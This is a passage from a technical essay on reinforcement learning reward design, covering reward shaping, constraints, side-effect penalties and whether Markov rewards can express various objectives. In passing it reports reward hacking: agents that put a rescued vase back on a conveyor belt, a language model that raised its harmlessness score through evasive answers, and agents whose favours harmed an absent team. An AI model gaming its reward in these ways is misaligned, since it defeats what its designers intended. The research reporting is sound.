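In the discounted sum of the shaping terms, every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to 0 as T grows. If runs end, the designer has to set the potential of every final state to 0. In both cases the shaping terms sum to −Φ(s₀), so every policy's return from that start changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

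Without the condition on final states, an agent whose run could end at a summit with potential 5 or at a hut with potential 0 would get a bonus of up to 5 for ending at the summit. Bahrpeyma (2026) warns in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a potential learned during training won't necessarily meet this condition, so the designer has to impose it.

Klassen points out that the ideal potential of a state is the return that the best policy would get from there. With that potential, every state has a value of 0 under the shaped reward, and the agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew those returns wouldn't need to train the agent, but a rough estimate can still help. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this shaping makes the same updates as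 an unshaped learner whose initial value estimates are based on the potentials. The shaping can speed up learning without changing the goal.

A penalty is supposed to change which policy is best. Suppose a designer subtracts 4 from the reward when the agent enters danger and adds 4 when it leaves. Without discounting, this is potential-based shaping with a potential of −4 in dangerous states, and it has no effect on which policy is best. A penalty on danger deters the agent only because leaving danger doesn't cancel it. Potential-based shaping also can't correct a reward that has the wrong sign for danger, because it preserves the best policy under that reward.

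Many added rewards don't have the potential-based form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies rewards written by language models, some of which include penalties for making no progress. These rewards aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate, but it can still change which policy is best. Bonuses given at every step are worse because they can make it worthwhile to delay finishing.

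If the designer knows nothing about how the environment works, the potential-based form is the only one guaranteed not to change the best policy, apart from rescaling the whole reward. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), a 2015 method seemed to turn any Markov reward into a safe shaping term, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that it can change the best policy. They proposed shrinking the added rewards to zero during training instead. The 2025 method uses the agent's value estimates to correct the bonus whenever it would make a worse action look better. Bahrpeyma reports that on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game that requires a lot of exploration, this method kept the benefit of exploration bonuses, while earlier corrections did no better than no bonus.

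### Shaping when the agent needs a minimum return

The proof assumes that the agent maximises its expected return. If utility isn't linear in the return, subtracting a constant from every return can change the agent's choices.

Take again an agent that only needs to reach 8, and suppose the starting state has a potential of 3. Shaping lowers every return by 3, so the agent now has to earn 11 from the task to reach 8. Let it choose between a sure 9 and a coin flip between 12 and 0:

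| Option | Return from the task | Shaped return | Chance of reaching 8 before shaping | Chance after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sure 9** | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| **Coin flip** | 12 or 0 | 9 or −3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Adding the shaping term makes the agent take the coin flip instead of the sure 9, so it fails half the time, even though this kind of term supposedly can't change the best policy.

The solution is to add the starting potential back to the return before comparing it with the threshold, or equivalently to lower the threshold to 5. If runs start in different states, each starting state needs its own correction. Some non-linear utilities don't need a correction. With exponential utility, subtracting 3 from every return lowers the value of every gamble by exactly 3. At β = 0.1, the coin flip between 0 and 10 falls from 6.20 to 3.20 and the sure 5 falls to 2, so the agent still prefers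 the coin flip.

Adding a constant can matter in practice even for agents that maximise expected return. Wiewiora's equivalence holds only if the rule for choosing actions ignores a constant added to all the values in a state. Bahrpeyma describes experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential improved learning in neural networks, though in theory it should not change the best policy.

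### Limits and multipliers

A designer may know how much of a harm is acceptable without knowing how to weigh it against reward. A delivery company might tolerate one minor collision per thousand trips but not know how many delivered parcels would offset a collision. A constrained decision process lets the designer set the limit directly. The agent maximises its expected return J while keeping its expected total cost J_C at or below the limit d.

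The usual way to solve this, as set out in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to look for

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of J − λ(J_C − d).

The number λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ. It tends to rise while the cost is above the limit and fall while the cost is below it. If icy roads make collisions more likely, λ rises until the agent drives carefully enough to meet the same limit. With a fixed penalty, the number of collisions could go up.

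Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that deep learning should use constraints instead of fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. One reason is that tuning a penalty weight can take repeated training runs. To make a neural network use half its parameters, they had to train it seven times with different penalty weights, whereas a constrained method can do this in one run. In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 penalty weights they tried hit the target, but the constrained method hit it with 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried for updating its multiplier. The constrained classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the penalised one closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight.

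They also argue that stated limits make accountability easier, because anyone can check whether a model meets a limit, and relaxing it is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement just as much but looks like routine tuning.

Sometimes no penalty weight makes the best action within the cost limit the preferred one. Suppose a courier can drive fast, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 10, drive carefully, for a reward of 4 and a cost of 5, or stay home, for 0 and 0. If the courier must pick one of these and the cost limit is 5, careful driving is best. If the limit is replaced by a penalty of λ times the cost, the courier prefers careful driving only when 4 − 5λ is greater than both 0 and 10 − 10λ. This is impossible because λ would have to be both below 0.8 and above 1.2. Ramirez and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in an example where the options vary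 continuously.

If the limit applies to *expected* cost, the courier can do better by driving fast half the time and staying home otherwise, for an average reward of 5 at an average cost of 5. The designer may not want this, since the cost is 10 half the time. But a fixed weight doesn't reliably produce this mixture either. Below λ = 1, the courier always drives fast, and above it, the courier always stays home. At λ = 1, both options are worth 0, so every mixture is equally good and the courier has no reason to choose this one.

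*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in a simple monitoring task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in a third region that lies between them. From the middle it has to move to one of the other two, and from either of those it can stay or return to the middle. Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the task. Suppose each step earns 1 in the middle and λ₁ or λ₂ in the other two regions. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both below 1, the agent spends half its time in the middle, which leaves too little for the other two. If the larger of them is above 1, the agent stays forever in the region that earns it. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same.

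To solve this, they keep updating the multipliers after training and let the agent observe them. Each multiplier then records how far the agent has fallen behind in one region. When it gets large enough, the agent goes to that region, and the multiplier falls again. No single policy along the way meets the requirements, but the agent's behaviour over time does. In a larger test with four regions, all 100 runs met the required shares of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%.

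None of this lets the effect of danger change sign. At any given value of λ, the agent maximises r − λ(c − d), which is an ordinary sum. Because λ can't be negative, a limit on danger can discourage danger or leave it alone, but can't make it attractive during a climb. Requiring a minimum amount of danger could make it attractive, but the agent could meet the requirement without climbing. A limit on danger outside climbs would be sensible, but its cost is y(1 − x), which again contains the product xy.

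A multiplier that varies with the state comes closer to matching the mountaineer's reward. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) uses one in a method that learns from human corrections. If the state shows whether the agent is climbing, the weight on danger could be 4 at home and 0 on the mountain. But the mountaineer's reward needs a weight of −5 on the mountain, and these multipliers can't be negative either.

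### When the side effect is part of the task

Penalties on side effects are meant to work for many tasks, so their designers can't know in advance which effects a task will need. Krakovna and colleagues compare an agent that could break a vase on its shortest path across a room with an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Both effects are irreversible, but only breaking the vase is unnecessary. A strict ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however much it was worth, so the researchers subtract a weighted penalty from the reward instead. They expect the penalty to outweigh the small gain from a shortcut but not the large gain from an omelette.

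A single penalty weight on breakage works if the task that requires breakage is worth more than the shortcut that causes it needlessly. If the shortcut is worth 1, the omelette is worth 50 and each breakage counts as 1, any weight between 1 and 50 deters the shortcut and still allows the omelette. If the shortcut is worth 5 and the task is a snack worth 2 that also requires breaking an egg, no weight works, because it would have to be above 5 and below 2. The size of the gain is only a rough guide to whether an effect is part of the task.

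The penalty compares the current state with a baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state. If there are ten states and an action makes four of them permanently unreachable, the simplest version of the penalty is 0.4. Alexander Turner and colleagues developed attainable utility preservation, which instead measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to do well on each of a set of auxiliary reward functions.

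The choice of baseline can make the agent undo its own work. In one test, the agent earns 50 for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, in which case the vase would have broken. The penalty therefore applies to the intact vase, even though saving the vase is the purpose of the task. As a result, many of the agents rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

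Comparing the world with its starting state avoids this but creates a different problem. In one test, set in a sushi restaurant, agents with this baseline took a dish off the belt so that a customer couldn't eat it, because eating is irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues get the best results by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is then penalized at most once for rescuing the vase, and gains nothing by putting it back. This fixes the timing of the penalty, but a rescue is still penalized as much as an accident of the same size.

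In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) object that penalties like these discourage an agent from starting a plan that would eventually have a large effect. They instead estimate the value of each action from the task reward alone, and subtract the penalty only when the agent chooses its next action. An agent making an omelette would then get out the eggs and the pan, and hesitate only before cracking the first egg. That is a good moment to find out whether its owner wants an omelette, which would supply the context the penalty lacks.

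More recent work has tried to replace the fixed weight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation but adjusts λ while the agent runs, with guarantees on how often violations occur. For agents based on language models, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) finds that researchers have mostly studied side effects by testing finished models, for example with simulated tools, or by blocking risky actions as they happen. One blocking method gives each action only the permissions it needs, and another stops actions that are hard to reverse.

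*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a side-effect penalty on language-model agents that do favours for one another, some of which harm a team that isn't present. Among favours designed as traps, the penalty reduced the share that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking fell by the same amount. The paper also tests automatic feedback that reports which later errors an agent's changes caused. The results suggest that this feedback helps agents keep granting favours while finding safer ways to do them. When the harm can be separated from the help, information about how to do so can be more useful than a larger penalty.

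### What additive rewards do well

Additive rewards remain the default for good reasons. Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear acceptable level. With a fixed penalty, the designer can optimise a single number using standard tools, while multipliers can oscillate and may need extra settings to stabilise them. Moderate tuning is often enough if nobody has to guarantee a particular level of the penalised quantity.

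A sum also makes it easier to see why an agent acts as it does. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, train an agent to predict the future total of each reward component separately. Because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + ⋯ + wₘQₘ(s, a),

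where Qᵢ is the predicted total of component i and wᵢ is its weight. In one of their environments, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the components include a reward for landing and penalties for crashing and using fuel. If the agent hovers and never lands, a designer can check whether it expects to crash or expects landing to earn too little.

Predicting every component is harder than predicting one total, and a simple version of the method performed worse than the standard algorithm it was based on. With two modifications, it performed slightly better than that algorithm overall across eight environments. MacGlashan and colleagues also measure each component's influence by how much the agent's action would change without it. A large component can have no influence if the agent would receive the same amount whatever action it took.

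Each component in this kind of decomposition can be any function of the current state and action, so the reward doesn't have to be separable in the elements of the action. The product of climbing and danger, for example, can be a component. Suppose the agent's predictions for some policy are 0.8 climbs, 0.5 dangerous moments and 0.4 climbs at dangerous moments. With weights of 3, −4 and 9, the policy is worth 2.4 − 2 + 3.6 = 4. If the designer lowers the weight on the product to 6, the same predictions give 2.8 without retraining. A different policy may then be better, but evaluating it would require new predictions.

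A summed reward can fail for reasons other than an interaction between its terms. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) describes a model that was trained on the plain sum of its helpfulness and harmlessness scores and raised the harmlessness score by making evasive statements. Transforming each score before adding them improved the answers, and the transformed reward is still separable.

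The product feature xy detects danger and climbing only when they occur in the same time step. If the danger comes on the approach and the climbing starts an hour later, xy is 0 at both times, and the agent gets the penalty for danger without the reward of 9 that should outweigh it.

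## Objectives that depend on the whole sequence of events

The value of the mountaineer's climb depends on whether the approach an hour earlier was dangerous, but a return adds up each step's discounted reward regardless of what happens at other steps. The designer can fix this by having the state record whether the approach was dangerous, then giving 12 for climbing after a dangerous approach and 3 for climbing after a safe one. Without discounting, the dangerous climb then gets the intended total of −4 + 12 = 8.

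Many other objectives depend on the whole sequence. *Global Reinforcement Learning* (De Santi, Prajapat and Krause, 2024) describes an agent that visits places to measure an unknown quantity. A second visit to the same place gives less new information than the first, but a sum of per-visit rewards gives both visits the same value. The paper also describes the opposite case, in which an agent builds a molecule atom by atom and some combinations of atoms are worth more than the atoms separately.

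Sometimes only the best or worst moment counts. A search for new drugs may be only as good as the best compound it finds, and a network route is only as fast as its slowest link. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, compare three routes through a small environment:

| Route | Rewards along the way | Sum | Worst step | Best step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 5 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
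| B | 4, 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0, 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Route A has the highest sum, B the best worst step and C the best single step.

Raising one reward can never lower the worst or best step, so these objectives produce interactions in size only. The Sharpe ratio, which investors use to judge a strategy, can produce sign reversals. It is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains (the square root of their variance). Over two months, the effect of a larger gain in one month depends on the other:

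| Gain in the other month | Ratio if this month gains 3% | Ratio if this month gains 7% | Effect of the larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.33 | −0.67 |
| 5% | 4 | 6 | +2 |

### What a Markov reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study tasks with several objectives. Each objective has its own reward function, and a rule ranks policies by their expected returns on all of them. A single Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, expresses the task if it ranks all policies in the same order as the rule does, with the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. They prove that such a reward exists only if the rule ranks policies in the same order as a fixed weighted sum of their expected returns on the objectives.

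A max-min rule, which maximises the lowest of the expected returns, can rank choices in a way that no single reward can. Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. One earns 4 on the first objective and 0 on the second, and the other earns 0 on the first and 4 on the second. Each action scores 0 under the rule. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives an expected return of 2 on each objective, so it scores 2. Under any single reward, the expected reward of the coin toss is the average of the two actions' expected rewards, so it can't be higher than both.

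Lexicographic rules rank policies by the first objective and use the second only to break ties. Suppose safety comes first and speed second. Fast and slow driving both score 1 for safety, and reckless driving scores 0. Fast driving scores 1 for speed, and slow driving scores 0. A driver who usually drives fast but is reckless one time in 10,000 loses 0.0001 of safety. With a weight of 1,000 on safety, this lowers the weighted sum by only 0.1, while driving fast the rest of the time adds almost 1. The weighted sum therefore ranks this driver above one who always drives slowly and safely, whereas the lexicographic rule ranks the slow driver higher. A larger weight can correct this case, but it fails for a driver who is reckless rarely enough.

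The weighted sum still ranks fast, safe driving first and only gets the order of other policies wrong. That order matters to Skalse and Abate because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training produces. Rules with thresholds fail their test too, whether the rule counts how many objectives reach a target or maximises one objective subject to a limit on another, except in trivial cases such as a target that every policy meets.

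Finding a suitable reward is much easier if the designer only wants a particular policy to be optimal. If the policy is stationary and deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state, a reward of 0 for that action and −1 for every other makes it optimal. This is little help in practice, because a designer who could write down this reward would already know what the agent should do in every state. It also doesn't work for policies that must be random. For example, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

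A task can also be a division of policies into good and bad ones. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in 2021 that Markov rewards can't express every such division, a result that Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. One of Skalse and Abate's examples, the instruction to always go in the same direction, shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent passes two junctions and turns left or right at each. If each turn has its own reward, then

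value(left, left) + value(right, right) = value(left, right) + value(right, left),

because both sides contain the same four rewards. The two good policies therefore can't both be worth more than the two bad ones.

### Why changing the rewards can't bend the return

Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can make an agent risk-averse by giving it a return that is always, for example, the logarithm of its old return. If two Markov rewards rank all sequences of states and actions in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns differ only by an affine rescaling.

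The proof resembles the earlier argument that only affine rescalings leave all choices between gambles unchanged, but it uses shares of discounted time in place of probabilities. For example, earning 3 at every step gives the same return as a sequence of 6s and 1s in which the 6s have 40% of the total discounted weight. Such a sequence exists whenever the discount factor is at least 0.5. The new rewards must also give the two sequences equal returns.

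The theorem covers every conceivable sequence, including those that can't occur in a given environment. In a tree-shaped environment, only one path leads to each state, so the state determines the full history. A designer who knows the whole tree can then make the return any function of the sequence. Skalse and Abate don't think this helps much, because it requires detailed knowledge of the environment and the resulting reward wouldn't produce the same behaviour in other environments.

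They raise a similar objection for instructions about what an agent *could* do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. In a known environment, an ordinary reward can express this instruction by penalising every state from which return is impossible, but no single ordinary reward expresses it in all environments. The same is true of side-effect penalties that measure which states an agent can still reach.

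### The axioms behind a sum over time

The theorem of Bowling and colleagues on the reward hypothesis starts from preferences instead. They prove that a Markov reward can represent someone's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for choices between gambles:

- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two gambles.
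- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four give every sequence of events a value whose average the person maximises, but they don't make that value a sum over time. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, does. Without discounting, it says that for any event and any two sequences that could follow it, the person is indifferent between two coin flips:

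- the event followed by the first sequence, or the second sequence alone
- the event followed by the second sequence, or the first sequence alone

Suppose a tourist values a first visit to the museum at 1, a second at 0 and a visit to the park at 1. The event is a museum visit, and the two sequences are another museum visit and a park visit. The first coin flip gives either two museum visits or the park alone, each worth 1, so it averages 1. The second gives either the museum and the park, worth 2, or the museum alone, worth 1, so it averages 1.5. The tourist prefers the second flip, which violates the axiom. This is the same test as the one with the Porsche and the Volkswagen, except that the elements are now events at different times. With discounting, the chances are 1/(1 + γ) and γ/(1 + γ) instead of a half each.

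Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, also use a weaker axiom called memorylessness. It requires that an event either leave the person's preferences about the future unchanged or make the person indifferent to everything that follows. Together with the first four axioms, it gives an event e followed by a sequence τ the value

u(e, τ) = r(e) + γ(e)u(τ),

where γ(e) is positive, or zero if nothing after e matters. This is the form that utility independence gave for two elements, so the past can't reverse preferences about the future. The tourist violates this axiom too, because the museum and the park are equally good at first but not after a museum visit.

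Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if a person's preferences satisfy the other three axioms for gambles but not necessarily continuity, each outcome can be given a list of values. The person compares these lists lexicographically, by the first value and then by each later one only to break ties. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to sequences of events. They add an axiom called Safety First, under which one outcome is so bad that a gamble with any chance of it, however small, is worse than any gamble without it. The person then compares plans by their chance of avoiding disaster, and by ordinary reward only if those chances are equal. A plan with a 1% chance of disaster and a huge reward is therefore worse than one with a 0.9% chance and a tiny reward.

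With lexicographic objectives, as with ordinary rewards, some stationary deterministic policy is best from every starting state if the discount factors are below 1. Constrained problems don't guarantee this. The courier, for example, did best by tossing a coin to decide whether to drive fast or stay home. Constrained problems can violate independence as well as continuity.

Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that objectives that can't be traded off at all may be less common in practice. When an agent has to estimate risks from experience, two estimates will almost never be exactly equal, so the second objective may hardly ever affect its choice. An earlier algorithm by Wray and colleagues avoids this by giving each objective an acceptable amount of slack, but this allows small trade-offs.

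### Adding the reward so far to the state

The expressivity theorems hold the states fixed, so one remedy is to add memory to the state. Take again an agent that needs a total of 8 and cares about nothing else. The first step pays 5 or 2 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a sure 3 and a coin flip between 6 and 0:

| First payment | Still needed | Chance of success with the sure 3 | Chance of success with the coin flip |
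|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that can't see the first payment succeeds half the time whatever it does. An agent that can see it takes the sure 3 after a 5 and the coin flip after a 2, and succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the state includes the total, the reward is Markov. It is 1 at the end if the total is at least 8, and 0 otherwise.

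Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) give a general algorithm in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*. Its inputs are the transition probabilities, the rewards, the number of steps and a function W that gives the value of each final total. It fills in a table with an entry for every combination of state s, total so far R and steps left t. With no steps left, the entry is W(R). With more steps left and no discounting, it is

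V(s, R, t) = max over actions a of the average of V(s′, R + r(s, a), t − 1),

where the average is over the possible next states s′. The table for the threshold task shows the values of the two actions with one step left.

The same method works for several objectives, with one running total for each. Peng and colleagues imagine a taxi with three time slots that can serve three riders in neighbourhood A, two in neighbourhood B, or one in each. One in each never scores highest on a weighted sum with positive weights. It does score highest on the square root of the product of the two totals, which is 1 for that plan and 0 for the others. Under that plan, the taxi has to leave A after one ride, so its best action in A depends on the rides it has already given.

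The table can be large. With 100 states, 50 steps and a whole-number reward from 0 to 10 at each step, there are 501 possible totals and about 2.5 million entries. A second objective of the same kind raises the number of combined totals to 501², or 251,001. Discounting makes the totals fractional, so the algorithm rounds them down to a grid. Peng and colleagues prove that the result is close to optimal if W is smooth. This proof doesn't cover thresholds, which aren't smooth, and rounding a total of 8 down to 7.9 could turn a success into a failure. The totals in the example above are whole numbers, so the calculation is exact.

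### Paying for changes in the objective

Some objectives that aren't functions of the total reward still require the agent to remember only a few numbers. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward at each step with the change in the objective. If the objective is the largest reward of the run, the agent remembers the largest so far and is rewarded only for improving on it. Rewards of 3, 1 and 5 become 3, 0 and 2, which add up to 5. For the Sharpe ratio, the agent remembers the average gain, the average squared gain and the number of steps. Any standard algorithm can then learn from the new rewards.

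This method also allows a penalty on the worst moment of a run. In a simulated moon landing, Nägele and colleagues penalised an agent for its top speed and compared it with agents penalised for squared speed at every step. Penalising top speed consistently gave a better trade-off between landing well and limiting top speed.

The results for investment were less encouraging. The agents divided money among 11 sectors of the US stock market, using data from 2006 to 2021. Agents trained on the exact Sharpe ratio averaged 13.33 in the training years, compared with 10.51 for agents trained on a common step-by-step approximation. In later test years, the averages were 0.51 and 0.53. The method optimised its objective better, but the agents had overfitted to the training years.

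### Predicting the whole distribution of returns

Distributional methods predict how likely each possible return is, rather than only the average. Abel and Ho mention 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues that combines these predictions with a running record of past reward, called a stock, and can handle goals such as keeping a return within a given range.

For each state, stock and action, the agent learns a distribution of future reward. After each step, it updates this distribution using the reward and its prediction for the next state. To choose an action, it adds the stock to each possible future reward and scores the resulting totals. In the last step of the threshold task, it predicts a certain 3 for the safe action and an even chance of 6 or 0 for the coin flip. It can use the same predictions if the goal changes from a total of at least 8 to a total between 7 and 9. With a stock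 of 5, the safe action now succeeds and the coin flip always fails. With a stock of 2, the safe action fails and the coin flip succeeds half the time.

The agent has to learn many numbers for each action instead of one. In longer tasks, a new goal can also change what the agent should do later, so its old predictions may no longer apply.

If rewards are discounted and the threshold is 8, the stock can start at −8, and after each step the agent adds the reward and divides the result by the discount factor. The agent reaches the threshold if the stock plus the future return is at least 0. Because of the division, the agent doesn't need to remember how many steps have passed.

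### Rewards after deployment

An ordinary agent no longer needs rewards after training, because its policy depends only on the state. Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that an agent whose state includes past rewards has to keep receiving rewards even if it has stopped learning. That can be impractical for robots that fold clothes or handle fluids, because measuring their rewards may require motion-capture sensors or thermal cameras.

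In one example, an agent's score is the lower of its totals on two objectives. A risky first action earns 4 on one of the objectives at random, and the agent then chooses which objective gets another 4. An agent that sees the first reward gives the next 4 to the other objective, so it always scores 4. An agent that can't see it guesses right half the time and averages 2. A safe first action leads to 3 on each objective, for a score of 3. An agent that won't see its rewards should therefore choose the safe action, but one that saw its rewards in training and can't see them in deployment will choose the risky action and average 2.

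Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards. If the designer knows the real rewards won't be available later, the agent should train on the predictions too. The model predicts the risky action's average reward, which is 2 on each objective, so the agent can learn that it won't know which objective needs the next 4.

### Replacing the sum in the Bellman equation

Many reinforcement learning algorithms use the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

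v(s) = r + γv(s′).

Tang and colleagues replace the addition in the Bellman equation with another operation. When the objective is the highest reward in a run, the equation becomes v(s) = max(r, γv(s′)), and when it is the lowest, v(s) = min(r, γv(s′)). The designer supplies this update rule and a value for the end of the run, which is 0 for a sum, −∞ for a maximum and ∞ for a minimum. Some objectives also need a final calculation. For an average, the agent learns the total remaining reward and the number of remaining steps, then divides the first by the second. Each state therefore needs a few learned numbers instead of one, but the agent doesn't have to remember past rewards.

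Forgetting earlier rewards does no harm when the objective is the maximum or minimum reward and the environment is predictable, because improving the rest of a run never makes the whole run worse. It can do harm when the objective is the average reward. Suppose an agent has just earned 0 and can finish with either one step worth 5 or three steps worth 4 each. If the 0 is counted, the single step gives an average of 2.5 and the three steps give an average of 3. An agent that has forgotten the 0 compares 5 with 4 and picks the single step, which gives the lower average over the whole run.

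Another difficulty is that when rewards are random, the average next reward is not enough to calculate the expected highest reward. Suppose an agent earns 5 and then has an even chance of earning 10 or 0. Its highest reward is 10 half the time and 5 otherwise, which averages 7.5. But the next reward averages 5, so taking the maximum of that average and the 5 already earned gives only 5. Tang and colleagues handle chance by learning distributions, but they leave open how reliably this learning converges.

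In the same stock-market simulation, their method averaged a Sharpe ratio of 1.12 in the test period, compared with 0.48 for Nägele and colleagues' method and 0.29 for the step-by-step approximation. The evidence that their method is better is weak, because there were only five runs and the standard deviations were 0.92, 0.79 and 1.22 respectively. In a moon-landing simulation, they also tried subtracting the variance of the rewards within a run from the return. The lander stayed in the air until time ran out, because a successful landing earns a large reward all at once, which increases the variance, as a crash also does.

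Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, combine maximums and minimums for tasks with two requirements. In one of them, the agent has to reach a goal at some point and never enter a hazard, even after reaching the goal. Let r be positive only at the goal and q positive only outside the hazard. The value of the run is

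min(the highest r during the run, the lowest q during the run),

which is positive exactly when the agent meets both requirements. With a sum, a large enough reward for reaching the goal could make up for entering the hazard.

The algorithm learns how well the agent can stay clear of the hazard from each state. It also learns to reach the goal, but caps the reward for the goal at this safety value. A plane that reaches its target airspace when it can no longer avoid crashing therefore gets a negative value. The method needs extra neural networks for the separate parts of the task, and the agent has to remember its best r and worst q so far.

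The proofs cover only environments without randomness, so Sharpless and colleagues tested the method on a simulated running robot with random disturbances. Under moderate disturbances, its peak success rate on this kind of task was 8% to 22% higher than the next-best method's. Under the strongest disturbances, all the methods did equally badly.

### Approximating the whole with a series of sums

If value depends on which places the agent has already visited, the agent needs a record of all of them, not just a few numbers. For 400 places, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible records, far too many for a table. De Santi and colleagues avoid this by replacing the reward for the whole sequence with a sum of separate rewards, solving the resulting problem, and then using the solution to calculate a better sum.

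Suppose an agent has time to visit two of three lookouts and should see as many fields as possible. The first overlooks fields 1 to 4, the second fields 3 to 5 and the third fields 6 and 7. Adding up the number of fields visible from each lookout gives the first two the highest total, 7. But both overlook fields 3 and 4, so together they show only five different fields, while the first and third show six.

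If the algorithm starts with the first two lookouts, it counts 4 fields for the first and 1 new field for the second, and the third would add 2. If it treats these numbers as ordinary rewards, the best plan is the first and third lookouts. It then recalculates the rewards for this plan and repeats the process until the plan no longer improves. The order of counting matters, because if it had counted the second lookout first, the rewards for the first, second and third would have been 2, 3 and 2, and no plan would have beaten the current one.

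The lookout reward is submodular, which means that an element never adds more value to a collection than it would to a smaller part of that collection. For these rewards, the quality of the approximation depends on the curvature k, the largest fraction of an element's separate value that can be lost when all the others are present. Here the second lookout loses the most, from 3 fields to 1, so k is 2/3. If adding an element never lowers the value, one round of the algorithm guarantees at least 1 − k of the best possible value, or a third in this case. If k is 0, the reward is a plain sum and the solution is exact. If a repeat visit adds nothing, k is 1 and the guaranteed fraction is zero.

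The guarantee is weaker for supermodular rewards, where an element adds at least as much to a larger collection as to a smaller one. Curvature then measures how much smaller an element's separate value is than its value with all the others present. The possible loss, as a share of the best value, is

(2k − k²) / (1 − k).

At a curvature of 0.2, the guarantee is 80% of the best value for submodular rewards but only 55% for supermodular ones. Above about 0.38, the supermodular bound guarantees nothing. De Santi and colleagues prove that part of this difficulty is unavoidable. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − k of the best value for rewards that combine a submodular part with a supermodular part of curvature k.

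The method requires the transition probabilities and solves an ordinary planning problem in every round. De Santi and colleagues tested it on three tasks in a grid of 400 places, with 20 runs each. It did significantly better than the best policy for the plain sum on all three, including two where the curvature guarantee doesn't help.

The method can fail on the mountaineer's reward. Danger adds −4 alone and +5 with a climb, so the reward is supermodular, but the guarantee doesn't apply because danger alone lowers the value. For supermodular rewards, the algorithm estimates the effect of adding an element by what that element adds on its own. If it starts with the safe climb, worth 3, it estimates the dangerous climb at 3 − 4 = −1 and stays with the safe one. If it starts with the dangerous climb, worth 8, it estimates that removing the danger would change the value by −5, so it stays there.

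## Actions made of several choices, and several agents acting together

A single action can also contain several choices. For example, a streaming service fills a page with a comedy, a drama and a documentary, then sees whether the viewer plays anything. Such a page is a slate, an action that makes a separate choice for each of several slots and receives one reward. With K options for each of M slots, there are K^M slates. Ten options for each of five slots give 100,000 slates, too many to try one by one.

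The simplest way round this is to assume that the slate's reward is a weighted sum of the slots' rewards, as *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under the Cascade Behavior Model* (2022) does. A weaker assumption, monotonicity, is that one slate is at least as good on average as another if each of its slots has at least as high an average reward as the same slot in the other. Under either assumption, a learner can build the best slate by finding the best option for each slot separately.

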